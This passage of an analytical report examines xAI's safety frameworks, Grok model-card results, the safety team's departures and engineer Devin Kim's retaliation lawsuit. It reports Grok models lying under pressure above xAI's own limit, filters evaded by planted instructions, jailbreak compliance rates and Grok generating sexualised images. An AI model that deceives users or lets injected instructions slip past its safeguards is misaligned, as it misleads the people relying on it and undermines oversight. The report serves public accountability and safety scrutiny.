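| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |

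Whoever insisted on publishing these figures did the public a service, because outsiders caught the breach by reading xAI's own documents. The safety team could evidently report a bad result, but there is no sign that it could delay a launch because of one. It was also willing to correct a mistake that few readers would have discovered. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier figures for harmful requests covered only English, although it had described the test as multilingual.

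### What SB 53 requires and what it changed

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new bill put into law the recommendations of a group of experts he had convened in the meantime. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) also judges it less stringent than SB 1047, but calls it the first standardised safety disclosure regime in the United States.

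California's *SB 53* lets each company decide how safe its models must be, but requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their most advanced models. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law firm Skadden's guide for its clients, adds that developers need procedures for reporting critical safety incidents to the state and may have to rewrite employment agreements to comply with the law's whistleblower protections. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

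The word "implement" matters most for xAI. In August 2025 the company could ignore its own limit and face nothing worse than a critical article, but from 1 January 2026 a similar breach might be illegal.

xAI published its next framework on 30 December. It kept most of the August text word for word, including both numerical limits and the clause about benefits, and made several changes that match the new law:

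- In August xAI had concentrated on misuse that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It now used the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition also includes a model that evades its developer's control.
- Before staff used a new model widely inside the company, xAI would review catastrophic risks such as the model's evading oversight.
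- The "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks, would carry out periodic audits to make sure that xAI followed the framework.
- In August xAI had said it would let employees report breaches anonymously without retaliation. It now said that it did.

The review of internal use addresses one of Stein-Perlman's complaints, but SB 53 also covers internal use. The law is the more likely reason for the review, because xAI had ignored the rest of what he wrote. The audits are weaker than they sound, because a risk owner who audits the handling of her own risk may not want to record that it went badly.

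xAI added no new thresholds, although it had said in August that it planned to. The limit on lying stayed at 1 in 2, after months in which critics had mocked it. In this case the law seems to have produced the document, and the safety team's earlier work supplied nearly all the words.

### The team leaves

By the time the December framework appeared, the people best placed to carry it out were leaving. Mu, Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour, all announced their departures early that month. Co-founder Jimmy Ba followed in February 2026.

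That month a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. The other comment from that time, that the company had no safety at all, went further than the evidence supports, because xAI was still running filters and tests. But "a dead org" may have been a fair description of the team, which had only two or three people before it lost its leader and the head of product safety. Musk replied that safety teams are powerless and that safety is everyone's job, but he did not dispute that little of the team was left.

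Musk was partly right about xAI, because its safety team did not have much power. The team had set a limit on lying and found that a model exceeded it, but the company released the model anyway. Musk himself could have given the team more power by saying that no model above the limit would launch until he had personally reviewed the reasons.

Making safety everyone's job works best for dangers that are easy to notice. An engineer who notices that Grok insults people can fix it without consulting a specialist. But nobody discovers by accident that a model lies more when it skips reasoning, or that a filter misses requests disguised in a particular way. In the Grok 4.1 tests, xAI's filter missed 3 per cent of plain requests for restricted biological knowledge but 20 per cent of those with planted instructions meant to confuse it. Somebody had to spend time building those attacks to find this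 out. xAI's own framework also conflicts with Musk's position, since it assigns each risk a named owner so that somebody is answerable for it.

### The letter to investors and the June 2026 framework

In May 2026, a month before SpaceX listed its shares, critics including Guidelight AI Standards, a group concerned with safety practices at AI companies, wrote to SpaceX's investors. Musk had more reason to listen to investors than to a blogger or a rival's employee, because they were about to decide what his company was worth. Investors also had a reason to care about safety, since a large fine or a ban on Grok would cost them money. But their interest in safety is narrower than a researcher's. Lawsuits over images can cost shareholders money, whereas a small chance of a catastrophe years away hardly affects today's share price. Even shareholders who are worried about a catastrophe can do little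 if Musk disagrees, because he controls the company.

On 30 June xAI replaced its framework again. European law explains the new document better than the letter does, though the letter may have helped. xAI cites the EU's code of practice in its footnotes, takes its list of risks from the code and uses the code's terms, such as "post-market monitoring". In August the EU would gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

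The new framework is stricter in several ways. It adds offensive hacking and harmful manipulation to weapons and loss of control as main risks. xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and says it may run smaller tests at other times, such as after a serious incident. It says it will develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and it has removed the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad test result. xAI no longer claims that its security can stop a motivated thief. It names the recognised standard its protections follow and says outside auditors have examined them, which is close to what Stein-Perlman had suggested. It also lists state-sponsored hackers and its own employees among the threats it has to plan for.

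But xAI removed both numerical limits. MASK no longer appears, nor does the rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Instead, xAI compares each risk with unpublished "risk tiers", adds a safety margin of unstated size and makes an overall judgement, without saying who makes it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), whose evidence cutoff was four weeks earlier, had already found that companies were issuing frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

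One explanation is that the law discouraged precision, because a company that must follow whatever it publishes can avoid penalties by keeping its limits vague. The timing fits this only moderately well, because xAI kept its limits in December, when it already knew what SB 53 would require. xAI may instead have dropped the MASK rule because the rule was bad, or moved its thresholds into a confidential version for regulators. Whatever the reason, readers can no longer show that xAI has broken its policy, which they could do in September 2025.

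Some of the old team's work survived the rewriting. xAI still sorts the behaviour it tests into the same three groups, and its paragraph on loss-of-control scenarios has not changed since August 2025. It also kept the plan to block the critical steps towards serious misuse, but no longer mentions the government bodies, testing firms and researchers who helped identify those steps. Mu and his colleagues therefore still influence how xAI describes its risks, but the two commitments that could have stopped a release lasted only ten months.

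### What xAI publishes about its newest models

The model cards have moved in the same direction. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, still began with malicious use and loss of control. Outside evaluators had tested an early version of the model. The company changed the format in July with SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and began to describe what customers could use the model for.

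SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. About twenty pages on coding, office work and engineering come before eleven on safety. The safety pages do contain more tests than the 2025 cards, and many of the results are good:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
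| Refuses dangerous chemistry requests | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gives in to standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Gives in to a public set of jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Helps with harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Lies under pressure (regraded MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |

On the hacking test, three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with 22.8 to 35.7 per cent of the same requests. The comparison probably favours Grok because xAI designed the test. But xAI also checked that Grok did not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the easiest way to get a good score, refusing everything.

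The fall in lying from 49 per cent to less than 2 is mostly impossible to interpret, because xAI changed the grading so that an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, since a model playing a zoo's salesman may be acting rather than deceiving anyone. But it could also leave real lies uncounted, because MASK creates pressure to lie largely by giving the model a role. To show how much of the improvement is real, xAI could regrade Grok 4.1's answers under the new rule or report Grok 4.6's score under the old one. On the new measure, Grok 4.6 lies nearly three times as often as Grok 4.5, though both rates are low.

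In the section on biology, xAI says that its framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that Grok 4.6 scored below these safety thresholds. The published framework gives no such thresholds, so nobody outside xAI can check the claim. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the practical virology test. Grok 4 scored 60 per cent on a text-only version in 2025, and xAI then described Grok 4's biology capabilities as expert-level and as the area of highest concern. A year later, xAI described the somewhat higher score as a sign that the model would give limited help to someone with training.

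xAI's safety reporting now barely covers loss of control. In its June framework, xAI says it tests agents in sandboxes and simulated deployments to find dangerous behaviour, but it reports no results from such tests for Grok 4.6, only scores for lying and for agreeing with users' mistakes. It lists the model's skill at AI research among its selling points, though Alexandr Wang and others fear that this skill could let AI development run out of human control. Meta, by contrast, tests whether its models can do the work of a senior research engineer because it regards that ability as a danger.

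xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) it gives safety two paragraphs, which describe "an entirely new safeguard stack" and report that only 3.3 per cent of risky dual-use requests got through on a newer version of its hacking test. The announcement has no figure for honesty or loss of control and no link to a model card, although Grok 4.7 uses a new and larger base model. If xAI has published no card elsewhere, it has repeated its conduct of July 2025, with the difference that SB 53 now requires a report with each new frontier model. The next version, Grok 4.8, was still in reported beta testing on 29 November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

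### Who does the work now

Some people at xAI are still doing safety work. For Grok 4.6, the company replaced its safeguards, built several new tests for biology and hacking, and corrected four sets of results within five days of publishing them. It could not have done this without competent people spending time on it. The new tests are at least as demanding as the ones Mu's team used on weapons and jailbreaks. In that respect, xAI has done better since the departures than the phrase "a dead org" suggests.

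It is much harder to find out who these people are and whom they can overrule. Meta gives its main safety duties to a director and lists a contact for its reports. xAI refers to risk owners and to legal and compliance reviews, but names no head of safety in its framework. At the end of the Grok 4.6 card, xAI thanks 14 outside organisations for running tests, nearly all of which measured how useful the model is. It also advertised safety jobs after the image scandal, so the safety work may now belong to engineers in several product teams, much as Musk said it should.

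This arrangement suits the dangers that xAI now measures best. An engineer in a product team can build a filter for nerve-agent questions, and both customers and regulators will welcome it. She is less likely to spend months looking for signs that a model is hiding its goals, because no customer has asked for that and neither California nor the EU tells xAI exactly how to do it. A new safety employee who wanted to study loss of control would therefore have plenty of room to do so, but she might be the only person at the company with that job.

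## Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI and his lawsuit

Devin Kim spent about two months on xAI's small safety team. In September 2025 he was dismissed by Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety. Kim says this happened just before he was due to present his safety work to xAI's leaders. Most of the public information about the case comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), the 18-page complaint that his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed on 9 June 2026. A complaint presents one side's case, so its claims about Ba and xAI are allegations unless other evidence supports them.

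### Why he joined and what he built

Kim had worked at Amazon and then at Scale AI, where he led a project that helped OpenAI's systems detect violent and pornographic material. He says Musk's public warnings about AI led him to believe that xAI would take the danger seriously. Before accepting the job, he asked to speak to Guodong Zhang, another co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and he says both conversations were important to his decision.

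This is unusually direct evidence of the credibility effect. Musk's warnings and Hendrycks's unpaid role helped xAI recruit a capable engineer who cared about safety and could probably have worked at a more careful company.

xAI had about 30 employees when Kim arrived in April 2024, and he says he lived in the office for four months. He built Starfleet Academy, a platform for collecting training data and evaluating models that thousands of workers eventually used. He also recruited xAI's head of information security and several of the engineers who created Grok's website. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools. He then led the creation of Nebula, which researchers used to inspect models' behaviour, analyse training experiments and automate deployment.

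His lawyers have an obvious reason to praise his work, but if they are even half right, he helped xAI build Grok considerably faster. In the earlier formula, the researcher needs a 6 per cent chance of leverage when the harm from faster progress (*a*) is 0.1. If *a* is 1 and nothing else changes, she needs 24 per cent. An *a* of 1 may be too high for Kim, because xAI would presumably have found someone else to build similar tools, though perhaps more slowly.

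### The warnings he says he gave

Kim held an ordinary engineering job for his first 15 months and raised safety concerns alongside it. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, he moved to the safety team full-time. He describes these warnings:

| Date | What he says he raised | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after xAI released an image generator | Hendrycks and Ba |
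| January 2025 | Grok might give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger biological tests and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
| August 2025 | A written report on racial discrimination by Grok | The legal department, Zhang and a member of the safety team; Ba received a copy |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress on the safety project | Musk |

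The discrimination report came out of a project that Kim began with Hendrycks in June 2025 to study Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. He felt he needed Paster's support because the subject was sensitive at xAI. He says he confirmed that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain groups because of how xAI had trained it. The complaint contains no measurements and does not name the groups, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the bias was.

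The weapons warnings are closer to catastrophic risk, and xAI's documents partly support them. In August 2025 the company reported that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and described tests and filters much like those Kim says he proposed in July. He also says he helped the safety team collect data on catastrophic risks. He may therefore have contributed to those safeguards, but he does not claim credit for them, and Norman Mu's team was already responsible for that work.

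The project that Ba ended was mainly about bias, which was a politically awkward subject at a company whose owner campaigns against "woke" AI. Kim's dismissal is therefore weaker evidence of how xAI treats people who work on catastrophic risk.

### Ba's alleged fatalism

Kim says that in autumn 2024 Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he simply wanted to create superintelligence as fast as possible. When Kim, Hendrycks and others later asked for more safeguards, Ba allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless." Kim also says he once raised the possibility that Grok could help someone develop anthrax, and that Ba indicated this was not a concern.

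If Ba meant the first remark seriously, he was a fatalist, but fatalism is a poor argument against the safeguards Kim wanted. Someone certain that superintelligence will eventually kill everyone still has a reason to prevent an anthrax attack before then. Fatalism is also an odd reason to hurry, because a fatalist would expect success to bring the end sooner.

Ba may have been joking. People who build AI do make grim jokes about it, and only Kim has described the conversation publicly. But Kim also alleges that in or around August 2025, Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that EU law required, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. According to Kim, Musk "ultimately had to intervene."

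This is probably Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model that xAI released that month even though it lied more often than the company's own limit allowed. Kim does not say which tests Ba tried to avoid, whom Ba misled or what Musk did about it. If the allegation is true, Musk may have insisted on the tests and then let xAI sell the model despite a bad result. An employee who learned of this would have seen that Musk could enforce a legal requirement, but that xAI did not treat its own limit as binding.

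### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Kim met Musk on Friday 12 September 2025 to report on the project, and planned a demonstration for the following week. On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the project was "not working out" and suggested they go their "separate ways." Kim telephoned Hendrycks, who joined the meeting and said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call and told him he was fired. Someone from human resources then took Kim's laptop and escorted him out.

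According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and reported that Ba kept changing his reasons. Kim messaged Musk to ask for his job back so he could continue his safety work, but Musk did not reply.

According to Kim, Hendrycks supported internal safety work as an adviser and pressed xAI's management privately, which the public could not have known at the time. But he could not protect one employee from dismissal, even by appealing directly to the co-founder responsible.

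Kim is suing xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, but not Ba. He makes five claims: two of retaliation under California's Labor Code, and one each of wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith that California law implies in employment contracts. He wants a declaration that the companies broke the law, compensation for lost pay and distress, punitive damages and legal costs. He does not name a sum or ask the court to make xAI change how it tests Grok.

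Some of this should be fairly easy to check. Kim names the people he warned, and his August report and his message to Musk should still exist. Hendrycks can testify about the dismissal, though he is now Kim's colleague and so not a neutral witness. The complaint is weaker on Ba's reasons. Kim's lawyers write that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations", but do not say what he accused Kim of. They also allege that xAI dismissed Kim partly to stop his shares from vesting. That motive would have nothing to do with safety, though a company could also want to silence a critic.

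xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, as Claims Journal reported. Ba does not appear to have answered the allegations publicly. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026 either, so a reader has a detailed accusation and almost nothing from the other side.

### Whom he blames

Kim's lawyers write that Musk "expected xAI to follow the law" and do appropriate safety testing, and that Ba ignored Musk's directives. The press noticed how gently they treated Musk. *xAI sued for firing an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* points out that the claim targets Ba, who had left the company earlier in the year.

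Suppose first that this account is accurate. Kim judged xAI largely by what Musk, its chief executive, said. He was right about Musk's views, but it did not help him. He reported directly to Musk at first, but after his promotion in December 2024 he reported to Ba, who by Kim's account had already told him that AI would kill everyone. A candidate who judges a company by its chief executive's statements therefore learns little about the person who will approve her projects and can dismiss her.

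Musk also left Ba in authority after he had reason to doubt him. According to Kim, Musk said at the meeting on 12 September that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Three days later Ba still had the power to fire someone who worked on evaluation. Musk did not act on Kim's appeal, and Ba stayed for five more months. Musk runs several companies and may never have read the message, but either way Kim's dismissal stood.

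There are also good reasons not to take the account of Musk at face value. A plaintiff gains several advantages by blaming the supervisor alone:

- If Musk wanted testing, Kim was upholding company policy when he complained, and Ba's decision looks like a personal reprisal.
- Kim can win money from the companies without showing that Musk did anything wrong, because an employer generally answers for a manager who retaliates.
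- Musk controls the companies that would have to pay, and may settle more readily if the lawsuit lets him blame someone who has left.

The timing could have helped with a settlement too. Kim filed on a Tuesday, and SpaceX planned to list its shares that Friday.

Parts of the complaint also fit poorly with its portrait of Musk. Kim's lawyers attribute Grok's praise of Hitler to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias, and write that Musk's stated goal was for the models to reject anything he perceived as "woke". Musk pushed xAI to increase the time people spent with Grok while the company relaxed its rules on sexual images, and he later dismissed safety teams as powerless. He may have wanted legally required tests and still resisted safeguards that made Grok less popular or less provocative.

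On either reading, an applicant should give Musk's warnings about extinction little weight. She would do better to find out who could cancel her project and speak to that person before she accepts. If Kim is right that Musk intervened over the coding model, access to Musk may also help. But Kim lost his job only three days after meeting him, so she would still need protection in her contract.

### What California law protects

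Kim relies mainly on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applied long before his dismissal. It forbids employers to retaliate against employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees do not have to prove that anyone broke the law. A law firm's article, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that a ruling for Kim could strengthen protection for people who raise concerns internally before going to regulators or the press.

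The rules on proof are fairly favorable to employees. Kim only has to show that his complaints probably contributed to his dismissal, even if Ba also had other motives. xAI then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. Section 98.6, the basis of his second claim, also presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut that presumption. The 90 days before 15 September 2025 began on 17 June, so they include his proposals in July, his report in August and his meeting with Musk, but not the warnings he gave the previous winter.

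His greater difficulty may be that section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous AI model is not necessarily illegal. Kim's lawyers cite a federal law against giving people information about making weapons. That law applies only if the supplier knows that the recipient intends to use the information for violence, and xAI rarely knows the intentions of strangers who question Grok. They also cite a California provision on generative AI, which reads more like a statement of policy than a prohibition. Their argument that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased may be easier to apply to a chatbot.

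SB 53, California's AI transparency law, fills part of this gap, but Governor Newsom signed it two weeks after Kim's dismissal, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier developers when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Kim's lawyers do not rely on any of these rules.

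Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would have covered only part of what Kim did. Its new protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Kim would probably have qualified after he joined the safety team in July 2025, but not while he was building research tools. His warnings about biological weapons might have met the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but his report on discrimination almost certainly would not have. An engineer who wants SB 53's protection has a reason to take a formal safety role, even if colleagues would listen to her more as an ordinary engineer.

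She should also put her warnings in writing, say which law she thinks the company is breaking, and send them to someone with authority. A conversation with an outside adviser like Hendrycks may not count. These steps would improve her chances in a lawsuit months or years later, but they wouldn't stop a manager from dismissing her the same evening.

### Influence from outside

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety created the post of president for Kim and put him in charge of its research mission and strategy. It called him a "Former xAI Leader" in the headline of its announcement and said he was joining from xAI, without mentioning that the company had dismissed him nearly nine months earlier. Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said Kim had "built systems at the frontier of AI development". Kim's work on Grok's tools thus helped qualify him for a job in AI safety, and the centre drew some credibility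 from xAI.

Kim reached a wider audience on 16 October, when he testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. The Council had planned an earlier hearing for 5 October, and Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath. The Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, and Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, reported that Speaker Julie Menin had never used that power before. The company missed the first hearing but sent a witness to the second.

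Kim told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. His figure is consistent with what other former employees told reporters about the size of the safety team. He also repeated Ba's alleged remarks and said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, though Kang gives no further detail about that accusation.

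The company's witness, senior manager of global government affairs Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. Several news organisations had covered the lawsuit four months earlier. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. That is unproven, and in large companies sometimes only the lawyers know about a lawsuit. But because SpaceXAI chose a witness who knew nothing about Kim, it did not have to answer his allegations. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Council's technology committee, complained that the company was "unable to produce answers to basic questions".

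Kim probably has more influence now than he had at xAI, mainly because he seems to have had so little there. At xAI he could speak to Musk, who could have changed Grok within days, but no known release decision changed because of Kim. He can now inform lawmakers and direct the work of a well-known organisation. Menin has proposed a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law. It would pay them only if a regulator took action and won. Kim's testimony is not known to have prompted the bill.

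There is no sign yet that he has changed xAI from outside either. At the same hearing, Menin showed that Grok could still produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. The Council can embarrass the company and question it under oath, but it has much less power over Grok than California or the EU has.

Kim could have done some of this without working at xAI. Jess Asato, a British MP who has said Grok made explicit images of her and is taking the company to court, testified at the same hearing. Zach Stein-Perlman read xAI's model cards and found that the company had broken its own safety policy. Kim could also have learned to build AI systems at another company and then led a nonprofit. But only someone inside xAI could have reported how many people worked on safety training, or what Ba said when they asked for more safeguards.

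The formula can include this benefit as *s*, the good that a researcher does after leaving because of what she learned inside. Joining then does more good than harm if *p* × *q* × *b* + *s* is larger than *c* + *a*. With *a* at 1 and the other starting values unchanged, setting *s* at 0.5 lowers the chance of leverage she needs from 24 to 14 per cent. If *s* is larger than 1.2, joining does more good than harm even if she has no chance of leverage.

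A researcher would be unwise to count on such a large *s*. Kim got his new job from Hendrycks, who had worked with him at xAI, had argued against his dismissal and ran a safety organisation. Few dismissed employees have such an ally. Kim also seems to have said little publicly about xAI's safety problems until he sued. By then, Grok had produced millions of sexualised images and most of his former safety colleagues had left.
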